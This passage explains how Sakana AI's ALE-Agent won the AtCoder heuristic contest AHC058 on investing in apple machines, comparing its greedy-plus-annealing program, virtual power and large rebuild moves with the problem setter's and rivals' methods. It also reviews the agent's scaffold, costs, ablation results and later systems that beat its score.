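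A real plan can have hundreds of purchases, so changing one plan into another takes many more steps. Price differences make this harder. If the search adds one expensive upgrade to a plan built on cheap ones, the program has to save for it, and the later purchases come late or not at all. The new plan then looks much worse, even if the expensive line would be the right choice in a plan built around it from the start.

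Iwata likewise says that methods which only slightly change each turn's investment target have difficulty switching strategy midway and often end in a poor local optimum.

### Choosing the line by trying them all

The third program avoids the switch. It builds a separate plan for each possible strategy and keeps the best one. itigo had concluded that a good plan ends by investing everything in one line, and the simplest way to find that line was to try them all.

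The program represents each strategy by a checkpoint, a particular level in a particular line, such as level 1 in line 8. For that checkpoint, it gets the upgrade as early as it can and then invests only in line 8. Ten lines and four levels give just 40 checkpoints to try.

For each checkpoint, the program builds the plan in two stages:

1. Before the checkpoint, it calculates how many turns it would take to afford the checkpoint upgrade if it bought nothing else after the current turn. It makes the choice that gives the smallest number.
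2. After the checkpoint, it considers only upgrades in the chosen line. It calculates how many apples it would have at the end of the game if it bought nothing else after the current turn, and makes the choice that gives the largest number.

The first stage decides whether to save or invest. Suppose the checkpoint upgrade costs 1,000 apples, and the program has 100 apples and earns 10 per turn. Saving takes 90 turns. If the program first spends its 100 apples on an upgrade that raises income to 15 per turn, it needs only 67 turns, so it buys that upgrade. If it instead has 900 apples and earns 10 per turn, saving takes 10 turns and buying the 100-apple upgrade first would take 14, so it waits.

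A three-stage version adds an intermediate checkpoint, such as an upgrade in a mid-range line that pays for the expensive one. The program aims first for the intermediate upgrade, then for the final one, and then spends everything on the final line. With 40 options for each of the two targets, there are 1,600 combinations. Checking all 40 upgrades on each of 500 turns for every combination would take at most 32 million evaluations, which a fast program can do in two seconds if each takes about 60 nanoseconds.

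This greedy method scored 831,401,060, slightly more than annealing, although it never revises a purchase. The two programs have opposite weaknesses. The greedy method invests in lines with a high A, but its timing is crude because it evaluates each purchase as if it were the last. It therefore assigns no value to a level-2 upgrade while level 1 is idle, even if it could start level 1 on the next turn.

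The fourth program therefore runs the greedy method first and gives the result to annealing. The greedy plan already uses a good line, so annealing can spend its time moving purchases earlier or later and swapping them, which it does well. The score rises to 843,057,477, which is 11.7 million more than the greedy method alone and 15.1 million more than annealing alone.

### Beam search

The fifth program keeps 5,000 partial plans after each turn. It ranks them by how many apples each would have at the end of the game with no further purchases.

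The program has to calculate this number about 100 million times, because it extends 5,000 plans in up to 41 ways on each of 500 turns. That leaves about 20 nanoseconds per calculation, which is far too short to play out the rest of the game. But once the purchases stop, the growth follows a formula of the t^(x+1)/(x+1)! type, so the program can calculate the final number of apples directly. itigo notes that the formula can be made exact with some effort.

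In the simple model, the exact formula for each line is a sum of four terms, one per level. If a line has B₂ machines at level 2 and r turns remain, those machines will lead to A × B₂ × P₂ × P₁ × P₀ × r(r−1)(r−2)/6 further apples, and the terms for the other levels are similar. Computing this sum replaces a simulation that might run for hundreds of turns.

The program also merges plans that bought the same upgrades in a different order. Three different upgrades can be bought in six orders, and ten in more than 3.6 million. All these plans end with the same powers and differ only in how many apples and machines they have collected. Without merging, near copies of one good plan could fill all 5,000 places and push out the plans that had started on a different line. To find the copies quickly, the program uses the powers P to compute a hash, a short number for identifying matching plans.

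Beam search without any annealing scored 844,045,589, about a million points more than the fourth program. It is good at choosing the line because it can develop plans for several lines side by side, each from scratch, without having to turn one plan into another.

Beam search's weakness, according to itigo, is investing for the future. It ranks plans as if purchases stopped now, which is also the fault in the second stage of the greedy method. An upgrade high up in an unfinished line costs apples immediately and adds nothing to the forecast until the lower levels work. A plan that includes one drops in the ranking and survives only if it stays among the best 5,000 until the missing upgrade is bought. A wide beam makes this more likely but cannot guarantee it.

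Annealing can repair some of these errors because it compares the final results of complete plans, so an early investment counts in full even if its benefit comes 200 turns later. The sixth program, which runs beam search and then annealing, scored 846,332,397. Annealing added 2.3 million points to the plans from beam search, much less than the 11.7 million it added to those from the greedy method. The beam search plans were already better, and finding them had probably left less of the two seconds for annealing.

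### How good was the expected approach?

Iwata describes the expected solution in general terms as using a fast, simple method to explore many overall investment plans, then spending the remaining time optimizing the promising ones. Both of itigo's combined programs fit this description, and the better one scored only 18,480 points less than the fourth-place entrant.

The program from *Learning to Discover at Test Time* that later scored slightly more than ALE-Agent on this problem divides the work in the same way. It builds several plans with greedy rules and a short beam search, then improves the best one by annealing. Its annealing edits and swaps single purchases but, unlike itigo's, also rebuilds parts of the plan. ALE-Agent and yosupo had also let their searches change large parts of a plan at once, so a search could still change lines after it had started.

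## How does ALE-Agent work, and which of its parts matter?

ALE-Agent uses language models to write hundreds or thousands of programs for the same problem. It tests each program, and the models then improve the best ones until time runs out. Sakana AI has not yet worked out which part of this design mattered most in AHC058. Experiments with other systems suggest that building on tested programs was essential, but that it may not have been essential to use the exact search rule or the strongest models.

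### The benchmark behind the agent

Sakana AI introduced ALE-Agent in 2025 together with ALE-Bench, its test for AI systems. Imajuku and colleagues built the test from 40 problems used in contests held up to the end of April 2025. A "lite" version contains ten of these problems, which are harder than average and cover many types. Each problem comes with its scoring program, a visualizer and the original contest ranking.

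In ALE-Bench, an AI system works on each problem in a timed session. It can run programs on test inputs, generate new inputs and draw the results without limit, but it can submit only one program for the final evaluation. Nobody may help it once it has seen the problem. The programs run in a sandbox, a closed environment that imitates AtCoder's judge. ALE-Bench then finds the rank the final score would have earned in the original contest and converts it into a performance on AtCoder's scale.

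Unlike a live contestant, the AI system cannot see other people's scores and guess from them what is possible. But the problems are public, so a model's training data may include solutions. Imajuku and colleagues checked whether models did worse on contests held after their training data ended and found no notable change. An AHC organiser also read the 12 strongest programs from one of the experiments and found no sign of copying from contestants.

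### The 2025 agent

The published version of ALE-Agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave the model expert advice and organised its attempts as a search over programs.

The advice consists of four prompts, each with instructions to think broadly and explain ideas before writing any code. One is for finding what slows the program down and speeding it up. Two are for improving simulated annealing, one through a better way to represent a solution and the other through a better neighbourhood, with a balance of small and large moves. The last is a suggestion to add or improve a beam search. An experienced contestant would ask the same questions in almost any AHC, and none of the prompts is specific to a particular problem.

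The search works as follows:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a first set of programs.
2. The agent runs each program on 50 test inputs. It ranks the programs by their scores and by the share of inputs they handle without an error.
3. It picks the highest-ranked program that it has not picked before.
4. It opens 30 conversations with the model at once. Each prompt contains the chosen program, the best program so far, the test results of both, and a piece of advice drawn at random.
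5. In each conversation, the model first describes a plan for improving the program and then makes three attempts to carry it out. The agent keeps the best of the three.
6. The 30 new programs join the pool, and the agent returns to step 3. When time runs out, it submits the best program it has found.

This is a best-first search, which always continues from the most promising result so far. An ordinary best-first search creates one new program at a time. Creating 30 makes it less likely that a good idea is discarded because its first implementation was poor. It also saves time, because the model can take several minutes to answer and 30 parallel answers take about as long as one.

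The rule against picking a program twice keeps the agent from spending the whole contest on one program. Suppose the best program scores 100 and another, which uses a different method, scores 95. The agent picks the first and generates 30 successors, the best of which scores 98 while the others stay below 90. It then picks the program that scored 98. If none of that program's successors scores above 95, the agent turns to the other method, even though the program that scored 100 is still its best.

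The search is wide but not very deep. Each round produces up to 90 programs, and each takes about ten seconds to test, so testing all 90 one after another takes about 15 minutes. That allows 16 rounds in four hours, but the agent probably ran fewer. It spent $100.33 per problem at $0.113 per call, which makes about 890 calls, or ten rounds. The final program therefore came from at most about ten successive improvements, though the agent tried hundreds of other programs.

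Sakana AI varied the design in live contests. For AHC046, an early version left out the expert advice and ran two searches in parallel, each generating 50 new programs per round. Every five minutes it checked whether it had a better program to submit.

### The December 2025 version

For AHC058, the agent used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both set to reason at length before answering. According to Sakana AI, the models write several programs at the same time, and the agent summarizes the test results as written insights, which it adds to the prompts for the next programs. Sakana AI calls this a self-learning mechanism, and the learning takes place in the text of the prompts.

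In some of its insights from AHC058, the agent compared the apple machines to investments with compound interest. In others, it worked out formulas for simulating the game quickly. It also noted that different opening strategies led to very different results, which is close to what the organisers considered the core of the problem.

Such notes can let the model apply a lesson from one line of work to another. A score shows which of two programs is better, but not why. If ten programs fail because they start saving too late, a short note can keep the next hundred from repeating the mistake. Without the note, the model has to work out the reason again from whatever programs are in its prompt.

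Imajuku and colleagues had designed something similar for the 2025 agent, a summary of earlier attempts, but left it out of the full version because a shared history might make the parallel attempts too much alike. In a simpler experiment, each model had to summarize its progress for its next attempt. DeepSeek-R1 often failed to write the summary, and on some problems it used up its four hours without much progress.

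According to Sakana AI, the 2025 agent sometimes failed to fix bugs, repeatedly exceeded the time limit and kept working on parts of a program that hardly affected the score. Better notes might reduce these problems, but Sakana AI has not reported how much the insights helped.

Sakana AI has published logs of the AHC058 run, but its announcement leaves much of the design unexplained, including whether the agent still creates 30 successors per program, how it divides work between the two models, which model writes the insights, and how the agent chooses among them. The announcement also gives the number of calls but not the number of programs tested.

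### Calls and costs

The agent made 4,773 calls during the contest, 2,654 to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro. A 2025 version that made one call at a time made about 80 in four hours, or one every three minutes. At that speed, the agent in AHC058 would have needed to run about 60 calls at once.

Sakana AI estimates that a person revises a program at most a dozen times in four hours. The agent made about 400 calls in the same time. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since some calls presumably produced insights or broken programs, and a person may put 20 minutes of thought into one revision.

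About $1,000 of the $1,300 bill, or about 21 cents per call, went to OpenAI and Google for use of their models. Most or all of the rest paid for servers and other infrastructure.

| | Benchmark runs, 2025 | AHC058 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro |
| Calls per problem | about 890 | 4,773 |
| Model fees per problem | about $100 | about $1,000 |
| Fee per call | $0.11 | about $0.21 |
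| Insights from earlier attempts | no | yes |

The models, the scaffold and the spending all changed between the two versions, so comparing their results cannot show which change caused the difference.

Sakana AI says more research is needed to find out which elements contributed most. Its analysis so far is that the number of calls, the expert knowledge and the self-learning mechanism all contributed. It has not published a run of the December agent with any of these removed.

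### What the 2025 experiments found

For the 2025 agent, Imajuku and colleagues did publish such a test. They also measured how language models performed without the agent, first with a single answer and then with four hours to revise their programs. In the single-answer test, a model could retry up to four times if its program failed, but it could not improve a working one.

| Model | Single answer | Four hours of revision | Cost of revision per problem |
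|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 769 | 1217 | $2.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 1352 | $11.13 |
| o4-mini-high | 841 | 1520 | $7.17 |

These are average performances over all 40 problems, on which people averaged 1260. OpenAI's o3-high had the best single-answer result among 22 models, at 1044. GPT-4.1 mini, a much weaker model, beat that by 173 points when it could test and revise its answers.

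o4-mini-high's results were more uneven than the averages show. After four hours of revision, its rating placed it in the top 11.8 percent of people, but ratings reward a contestant's best results. It reached a performance of 1600 on only 32.5 percent of problems, compared with 56.2 percent for people with a similar rating.

Imajuku and colleagues then tested ALE-Agent on the ten lite problems, starting with a basic version and adding its two techniques in turn (an ablation). All versions used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

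| Version | Short contests | Long contests | All ten | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic revision loop | 1121 | 1213 | 1167 | $7.64 |
| With expert advice | 1448 | 1079 | 1264 | $11.12 |
| With expert advice and tree search | 2285 | 1474 | 1879 | $100.33 |

The advice seems to have helped in short contests, where performance rose by 327 points, but in long ones it fell by 134. Each figure is an average over five problems, and the agent ran only once on each, so either change could be partly luck. This version was also the first to make three attempts at each plan, which may explain some of the gain.

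Tree search made a much larger difference, adding 615 points overall. But it also raised the number of calls from about 80 to about 890, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the search from the benefit of trying more programs. The basic loop made one call at a time and ran out of time before it could spend the same $100. An agent has to make calls in parallel to spend that much in a four-hour contest.

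Every run stopped after four hours, even on problems that people had a week or more to solve. The lower results in long contests may therefore reflect a lack of time as well as a lack of ability.

One problem, AHC039, also raised the agent's average a lot. The agent reached a performance of 2880 on it, which would have earned fifth place in the original contest. Without AHC039, the agent's average falls from 1879 to about 1768.

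### Are more attempts enough?

In principle, an agent could win a contest just by writing enough programs. If one program in 1,000 is good enough to win, a person who writes 12 has about a 1 percent chance of producing a winner. An agent that writes 1,000 has a 63 percent chance, and one that writes 4,773 has a better than 99 percent chance.

The argument fails if good programs are so rare that even thousands of independent attempts miss them. This happened when gpt-oss-120b wrote 25,600 separate programs for AHC058, the best of which scored only 772 million. If one program in 10,000 had been good enough to win, the chance of finding at least one would have been 92 percent.

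*Learning to Discover at Test Time* reports that the same model scored 848 million with the same number of attempts when it could learn from them. The method, TTT-Discover, starts new attempts from promising earlier programs, as ALE-Agent does. It also trains the model on the results during the search, which ALE-Agent is not known to do.

An experiment on another task separated these two effects. The aim was to write the fastest GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, for a calculation used in predicting protein structures. The best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

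| Trains the model during the search | Builds on earlier programs | Best running time in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 5,352 |
| yes | no | 5,274 |
| no | yes | 2,061 |
| yes | yes | 1,203 |

Building on earlier programs cut the time by 61 percent without training, while training alone cut it by less than 2 percent. ALE-Agent's design is closest to the third row, though its written insights may substitute for training. These results come from a single task in a different kind of programming, but they support the view that tree search helped ALE-Agent by giving each attempt a better starting point, not only by increasing the number of attempts.

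### Did it take the best models?

Better models help when everything else stays the same. In the single-answer test, GPT-4o averaged 585 and the newer o3-high averaged 1044. But several later systems have beaten ALE-Agent's score on AHC058 using models that anyone can download. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, Guidance-TTT, with three others. Three of the four scored higher than ALE-Agent, and OpenEvolve scored lower. The table also includes ALE-Agent and the plain attempts by gpt-oss-120b.

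| System | Models | Attempts | Score in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts | gpt-oss-120b | 25,600 | 772.4 |
| OpenEvolve | GLM-5.2 | 500 | 809.9 |
| ALE-Agent | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 4,773 calls | 848.37 |
| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b | 25,600 | 848.41 |
| SimpleTES | gpt-oss-20b | not given | 849.3 |
| Guidance-TTT | Qwen3-14B and GLM-5.2 | 3,840 | 850.1 |

A fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b, did better in SimpleTES than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did in ALE-Agent. GLM-5.2 produced both the highest and the second-lowest scores. In Guidance-TTT, a small model suggests changes in plain language and learns from the results, while GLM-5.2 turns the suggestions into programs. OpenEvolve had far fewer attempts, so its lower score may be due to its budget as well as its design.

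Model size still mattered in Guidance-TTT. On AHC058, a guide with 14 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) gave better results than one with 8 billion. Both found similar main ideas, but the larger one adapted them better to the state of the game.

None of the later systems had to finish in four hours. GLM-5.2 also came out after people had published solutions to AHC058, so it may have learned from them. The gpt-oss models could not have, because OpenAI released them in August 2025, before the contest. Their results show that a search can reach the winning score without a top model, but not that it could have done so during the contest, where a better model has the advantage of needing fewer attempts.

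Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2026) compares models without an elaborate scaffold. Each model goes through the same simple revision procedure for 1 to 16 rounds. For the one-round result, Sakana AI collects 15 answers and uses the one with the median score on 50 test inputs. The median reflects the typical quality of a model's programs, whereas ALE-Agent benefits from the best program among thousands.

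By 2026, most models in this test could write programs that worked. Stanford University's AIMS Lab, which republishes data from the benchmark of Imajuku and colleagues, lists the share of valid programs for 102 models. The share was 99.5 percent for GPT-5.2 at its high setting, 98 percent for o4-mini-high and 92 percent for gpt-oss-20b. Claude Fable 5 had 96 percent, less than o4-mini-high, although it is a much newer model. The share of valid programs is therefore a poor guide to which model writes better programs, and an agent that can test and retry can easily recover from an occasional failure.

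### How much does the scaffold matter?

A poor scaffold can make a model perform worse. Imajuku and colleagues also tested OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it averaged 903 on the lite problems, while the same model reached 1198 by just revising its program for four hours. OpenHands often stopped long before the time limit. They put its cost at $3.25 per problem and $0.134 per call, which implies only about 24 calls per problem.

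The differences are smaller among scaffolds that keep working until the end. *KAPSO* (2026) presents an agent that also used Gemini 2.5 Pro and averaged 1909 on the lite problems, against ALE-Agent's 1879. Running it on all ten problems cost $915, compared with $1,003 for ALE-Agent. A 30-point lead on ten problems is too small to show that one scaffold is better, and *KAPSO* warns that results from so few contests may be noisy.

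*The FM Agent* (2025) reports that its system had a larger advantage over ALE-Agent. FM Agent reached a performance of 2000 on five of the ten problems, compared with three for ALE-Agent, and averaged 1702 in long contests, compared with 1474. The 2025 version of ALE-Agent was evidently not the best possible design, especially for long contests.

Another way to test the agent is to see how much its finished programs can still improve. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin did this in *ShinkaEvolve*, using a Sakana AI system of the same name built for a wider range of tasks. The system keeps a collection of programs, has several language models change and combine them, and rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones. It improved the scores of ALE-Agent's solutions to ten problems by about 2.3 percent on average over 50 rounds.

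Small gains in score can matter a lot in these contests. On AHC039, ShinkaEvolve improved ALE-Agent's score by 1.3 percent, from 550,647 to 558,026, which would have moved the program from fifth place to second. The improvement shows that ALE-Agent had stopped well short of what was possible, but it does not prove that ShinkaEvolve has the better search method, because ShinkaEvolve started from a finished solution and used newer models, including GPT-5.

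Even the wording of the instructions can affect the result. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes an experiment on AHC039 that varied only the values in a coding agent's instructions. Openness, which favours new ideas, gave the best score, higher than the winning human program's. Conservation, which favours caution and established ways, gave a worse score than instructions without such values. ALE-Agent's random advice may have a similar effect to openness, since it repeatedly prompts the model to consider a different approach.

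A fixed search rule may matter less as models improve. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 30 such rules with equal budgets, in which none reliably beat a simple baseline across models and problems. In the paper's own system, a coding agent chooses which earlier programs to study and what to try next. The system's programs would have placed first in seven past AHCs.

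But AgentDiscover still has a lot of scaffolding. It stores every idea and program in a database, tests candidates separately from the agent, and regularly starts a new session so the agent doesn't get stuck in its earlier reasoning. Like ALE-Agent, it has a reliable test and a memory of past attempts. The main difference is that in AgentDiscover the language model chooses where to continue, while in the 2025 version of ALE-Agent a fixed rule did.

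### What does more spending buy?

Extra attempts bring smaller and smaller gains. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) measured this on 47 engineering tasks, such as charging a battery quickly without damaging it. Language models started from a working solution and tried to improve it step by step. The chance that the nth attempt brought an improvement was roughly proportional to 1/n. The size of the improvements fell similarly, so the tenth improvement was about a tenth as large as the first.

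Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent's first attempt always brings an improvement, the second does so half the time, the third a third of the time, and so on. The expected number of improvements after n attempts is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. If the first improvement counts as 1, the total gain is a similar sum over the improvements.

| Attempts | Expected improvements | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
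| 12 | about 3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | about 5 | 2.3 |
| 4,773 | about 9 | 2.8 |

Going from 100 attempts to 4,773, almost 48 times as many, increases the total gain by less than a quarter. For many practical purposes, that would not be worth the extra attempts. In a contest, it can decide the result, since itigo's beam search scored only 0.5 percent less than ALE-Agent and would have placed tenth.

Whether the attempts run in parallel or build on one another also matters. *Frontier-Eng* found that parallel attempts add variety, but that long chains of revisions remain crucial for the hardest improvements when the budget is fixed. In a four-hour contest, spending more mainly allows more parallel attempts, because the time limit restricts the length of each chain. If each call takes three minutes, a chain can have at most 80 calls. A faster model would allow longer chains, and a better one could achieve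 more with each call.

High spending alone therefore probably does not explain ALE-Agent's place among the leaders. The money was useful because the agent could test its programs and build on the best ones. The two strong models probably let it make enough progress in four hours. The value of the written insights is the least certain, because Sakana AI has published no comparison without them.

None of this explains why the agent finished first rather than second. It ran only once and led by only 0.08 percent. The models' answers and the choice of advice both involve chance, so a second run with the same design could easily have finished below yosupo.

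Repeated runs could settle much of this. Sakana AI could compare the full agent with three reduced versions: one without the insights, one without the expert advice and one with a single model. Five runs of each of the four versions on AHC058 would cost about $26,000 at the original run's price.

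## What did the winning program do differently?

ALE-Agent's winning program builds plans with a greedy method and then improves them by simulated annealing, one of the combinations itigo expected. But its greedy method assigns value to machines that cannot produce anything yet, and its annealing can discard a large part of a plan and rebuild it. The program is also very fast. Sakana AI describes these features without formulas, so some of the detail here is inferred from the rules of the game.

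### Virtual power

The game starts with one machine of every type, each with zero power. The first upgrade to a type costs the listed price and raises its power to 1, the second costs twice the listed price, and so on. Each type's output is its number of machines multiplied by its power, so a type with zero power produces nothing, however many machines it has.

This causes a problem for an ordinary greedy rule, which values a purchase by how many apples the program would have at the end if it bought nothing else. Suppose 20 turns remain. In one line, the apple machine has a productivity of 10 and a power of 1, and the levels above it are idle. The program can afford one upgrade at level 1 and one at level 2, but it can buy only one per turn.

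| Purchases | Apples the line makes in 20 turns |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Level 1 only | 2,100 |
| Level 2 only | 200 |
| Level 1, then level 2 | 11,790 |
| Level 2, then level 1 | 13,310 |

On its own, the level-2 upgrade brings in no extra apples, because the level-1 machines it adds each turn have no power. The greedy rule subtracts the price, scores the upgrade as a loss, and buys level 1 first. But buying level 2 first gives 13 percent more apples for the same money, because level-1 machines start to accumulate a turn earlier.

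The agent's remedy is virtual power. According to Sakana AI, the greedy method values machines that are not yet operating as if they were. The agent's actual formula may differ, but in the simplest version, the program assigns some power to any idle level below the upgrade it is valuing. If it assigns level 1 a power of 0.5, its forecast for the level-2 upgrade rises from 200 apples to 6,850. The forecast for the level-1 upgrade stays at 2,100, so the program buys level 2 first. In this example, any assumed power above about 0.14 leads to the same choice.

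Jiang and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary greedy rule, which accepts only improvements, fails. A plan is worth 100, either of two upgrades alone reduces it to 90, and both together raise it to 160. The rule never buys either upgrade because the first one lowers the plan's value. Virtual power could help by crediting the first upgrade with part of what the pair will earn.

The risk is that level 1 turns out to be too expensive and the program never buys the missing upgrade, which wastes the apples spent on level 2. The program can still reject such a plan when it compares complete plans by their final number of apples.

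itigo's beam search also undervalues early investment in an unfinished line and leaves the repair to annealing. ALE-Agent changed the forecast itself.

### Many different starting plans

The greedy method also has adjustable parameters and a random element. The program first runs it in many variations, which Sakana AI says makes the starting plan robust across different inputs.

One fixed rule probably wouldn't suit all 150 test inputs. According to the problem statement reprinted in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, the productivity of a line ranges from 1 to 100, and the listed prices range from 1 to 1.25 trillion apples. A rule that favors buying upper levels may do well when they are cheap but waste most of the game on saving for them when they are expensive. Randomness also lets the program choose the second- or third-ranked purchase, which may lead to a better plan later.

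Greedy plans take little compute. A complete plan needs at most 41 valuations on each of 500 turns, or 20,500 in all. If each valuation takes 50 nanoseconds, the program can build a plan in about a millisecond and 200 plans in about a tenth of its two-second time limit.

itigo's greedy method with checkpoints tries every possible target instead. Random variation doesn't depend on knowing that a good plan ends in a single line, but it may never try the right one.

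### Moves that rebuild the plan

The annealing stage uses the usual small moves, such as changing one step of the plan or swapping two steps. The agent added three large moves that use greedy methods to reorganize much of the plan. Sakana AI says its analysis confirmed that the large moves contributed significantly to the final score, though it gives no figure.

The source does not describe the three moves individually, but one might keep all purchases up to turn 200, delete the rest and let the greedy method fill the remaining 300 turns. With different parameters or random choices, the greedy method may invest in another line during those turns.

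This is much easier than changing lines one purchase at a time because of the scoring rule. AtCoder awards 100,000 × log₂(S) points for each input, where S is the final number of apples. If a plan halfway between two lines ends with a tenth as many apples as the original, it loses about 332,000 points. At an illustrative temperature of 10,000, annealing would accept a loss of that size about four times in 10^15 attempts. Splitting the change into smaller steps helps little, because the search still has to go through the bad plan in the middle.

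A greedy rebuild skips the bad plan by producing a complete plan in which the new line already works, so annealing compares two finished plans. The new plan may still be slightly worse, because many small changes have already improved the old one. If the new plan ends with 5 percent fewer apples, it loses about 7,400 points, and annealing accepts it 48 percent of the time at the same temperature. Small moves can then improve the timing of the new purchases, perhaps until the new plan scores higher than the old one.

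This is why it helps to have large moves within the annealing as well as many starting plans. A program that only chooses among starting plans has to choose one before it knows how good each could become. Large moves let it reconsider that choice after it has improved the first plan.

Large moves are slow, however. Rebuilding 300 turns takes up to 12,300 valuations, or about 0.6 milliseconds at 50 nanoseconds each. If a small move takes 2.5 microseconds and only one move in 100 is large, the large moves still take about 70 percent of the time. The program has to limit how often it makes them or speed them up.

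### Speed

Sakana AI says that, among other things, the program used a fast simulation function and precomputed tables, and skipped redundant work. The rules of the game make several such optimizations possible.

The program buys nothing while it saves up for an upgrade, so it doesn't need to simulate every turn. The four-term formula behind itigo's beam search gives the apples that a line makes over any g turns without a purchase, and similar, shorter sums give the new numbers of machines. The program can skip 60 turns of saving, for example, in one calculation. The parts that depend only on g, such as g(g−1)/2, are the same for every line and every plan. There are four of them for each g from 1 to 500, so the program calculates all 2,000 once at the start and stores them in a table.

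The program can also avoid repeating work. If a small move changes the purchase on turn 400, the first 399 turns stay the same, so a program that has saved the state of the game at that point needs to simulate only the last 101. If the plan uses just three of the ten lines, it can also skip the other seven. Together, these shortcuts save about 94 percent of the work for that move. The winning program may not use exactly these shortcuts, but the later AI program in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* saves intermediate states for this purpose.

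None of these techniques is unusual in heuristic contests. Sakana AI says the agent applied them in more detail than a person would have time for. This is plausible, because a person in a four-hour contest has to divide the time between making the program faster and finding a better method, while the agent could work on both at once.

### How the ideas arose

The agent's contest notes contain some of the reasoning behind the program, including a comparison to compound interest, fast formulas and a remark on opening strategies. Sakana AI says the formulas appeared early on.

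The comparison with compound interest fits part of the problem. An apple that arrives early can pay for an upgrade, and the apples from that upgrade can pay for the next one. But unlike a savings account, which pays the same rate on every coin, a machine becomes more expensive to upgrade each time. The first ten upgrades cost 55 times the listed price, and the next ten cost 155 times that price. A program that kept reinvesting in its best machine would soon be paying too much for each increase in power.

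The formulas probably led to the fast simulation function, and the observation about openings is a natural reason to try many starting plans. It is less clear where virtual power and the large moves came from, because Sakana AI does not link either to a particular note.

People may have suggested large moves in general terms, since one of the 2025 agent's prompts included advice to balance small and large moves. Sakana AI does not say whether the December version still had this prompt. Even if it did, the agent had to work out how to rebuild a plan for apple machines.

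Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem under the name itigo, read the logs after the contest. He saw that the agent had tried a vast number of variations in promising directions and found a clever form of annealing that he had not anticipated. He had expected a successful contestant to need an insight into the greedy method, gained by experimenting with the problem, but he did not find this step in the logs.

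Nochide does not say what that insight is. It may be that a good plan ends in a single line, which is the idea behind his own greedy method. If so, the agent succeeded without it by writing a program that could change lines during the search.

### yosupo's program

Iwata says the agent's advantage over the runner-up, yosupo, seems to have come from rebuilding the plan with a diversified greedy method. He says both programs were based on local search, which repeatedly changes a complete plan, and both used large neighbourhoods, meaning they could change a huge part of the plan at once.

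Iwata is right to be cautious, because the two programs probably also differ in speed and in many small choices, any of which could account for a gap of 0.08 percent. Running the agent's program again without its large moves, or with a single greedy rule for rebuilding, would show how much each feature added to its score.

Converting points back into apples makes the programs easier to compare. The winning program ended with about 10^17 apples on a typical input.

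| Program | Score in millions | Apples on a typical input, compared with ALE-Agent | How the final search can change a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| itigo's greedy method, then annealing | 843.06 | 22% fewer | small changes |
| itigo's beam search, then annealing | 846.33 | 9% fewer | small changes |
| yosupo | 847.67 | 3% fewer | small and large changes |
| ALE-Agent | 848.37 | | small changes and greedy rebuilds |
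| TTT-Discover | 848.41 | 0.2% more | small changes and partial rebuilds |
| Guidance-TTT | 850.08 | 8% more | includes coordinated changes at several levels |

The four programs with the highest scores can all make more than small changes, which supports Iwata's view that large neighbourhoods were important. ALE-Agent's program has the same two stages as itigo's first program, so the 22 percent difference between them reflects everything the agent did differently, including virtual power, the large moves and the faster code.

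AI systems wrote the last two programs after the contest. Guidance-TTT's program, which Jiang and colleagues describe, also accounts for how an upgrade affects production further down the line. It changes its investment rule 30 and 60 percent of the way through the game. Its score shows that the winning program left room for improvement.

### How original was it?

Sakana AI says the agent autonomously discovered a novel algorithm that outperformed the problem setters' intended solution. The agent did outperform that solution, but three people also beat itigo's best sample program. Beating that program was a strong result, but it did not necessarily require a new idea.

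The comments of Iwata and Nochide are better evidence of novelty. Iwata says that ALE-Agent had tended to choose methods that a problem's author would expect, and had placed highly by implementing and optimizing them well, but that in AHC058 it found a solution that exceeded the author's expectations. Iwata knows the field well. He won the TopCoder Open, another programming contest, in 2010, and his scores in trial runs before an AHC sometimes exceed those of the eventual winner.

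Nochide, who ranks 24th in the world in these contests, was stunned by the result, so the method was not an obvious one. He thinks people were still better at the greedy part and still reason more accurately than the agent, but this is his impression from reading the logs, and nobody has tested it. The win refutes his earlier belief that a high score would be impossible without the insight he had in mind.

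The use of large neighbourhoods in this problem surprised the experts, although the general method is old. Paul Shaw introduced large neighbourhood search under that name in 1998, for planning delivery routes. His program removed some customers from a set of routes and searched for a better way to put them back. ALE-Agent's large moves do much the same with purchases. Simulated annealing is older and goes back to a 1983 paper by Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi.

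The contestant yosupo also saw that the method suited the problem during the same four hours. The later program in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* also rebuilds parts of its plan. The search that produced it started from scratch with a language model that predates the contest, so this was probably a separate discovery. Since a person and two AI systems arrived at similar designs, the design is more likely a good answer to the problem than an exceptionally imaginative idea.

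Virtual power has a better claim to originality. Sakana AI calls it unique, and neither Iwata nor Nochide mentions anyone else using it. The underlying idea is more familiar, since people often value an investment by what it will earn once the rest of a project is in place. The later program also estimates how much future production an upgrade is likely to create, though perhaps in a different way. Without a comparison with other entrants' programs, it is hard to say whether virtual power was new even in this contest.

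The winning program is original engineering, but Sakana AI overstates the result when it writes that it proves AI capable of "original scientific discovery". The agent combined known methods in a way that two experts had not expected, added at least one clever rule of its own and implemented everything extremely well. Few people could have done this in four hours. A scientific discovery, however, should also give people knowledge they can use beyond the problem at hand. Virtual power might do so if it improved programs for other problems in which investments are worthwhile only in combination, but Sakana AI has not reported such a test.

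## How strong is ALE-Agent over many contests, and how does AI fare against the world's best?

ALE-Agent's results before AHC058 were good but uneven, and even after the win its rating ranked only 66th among active contestants. The best AI systems have since far surpassed that level. In July 2026, an OpenAI system beat twelve of the world's strongest human contestants by a wide margin.

### ALE-Agent's record

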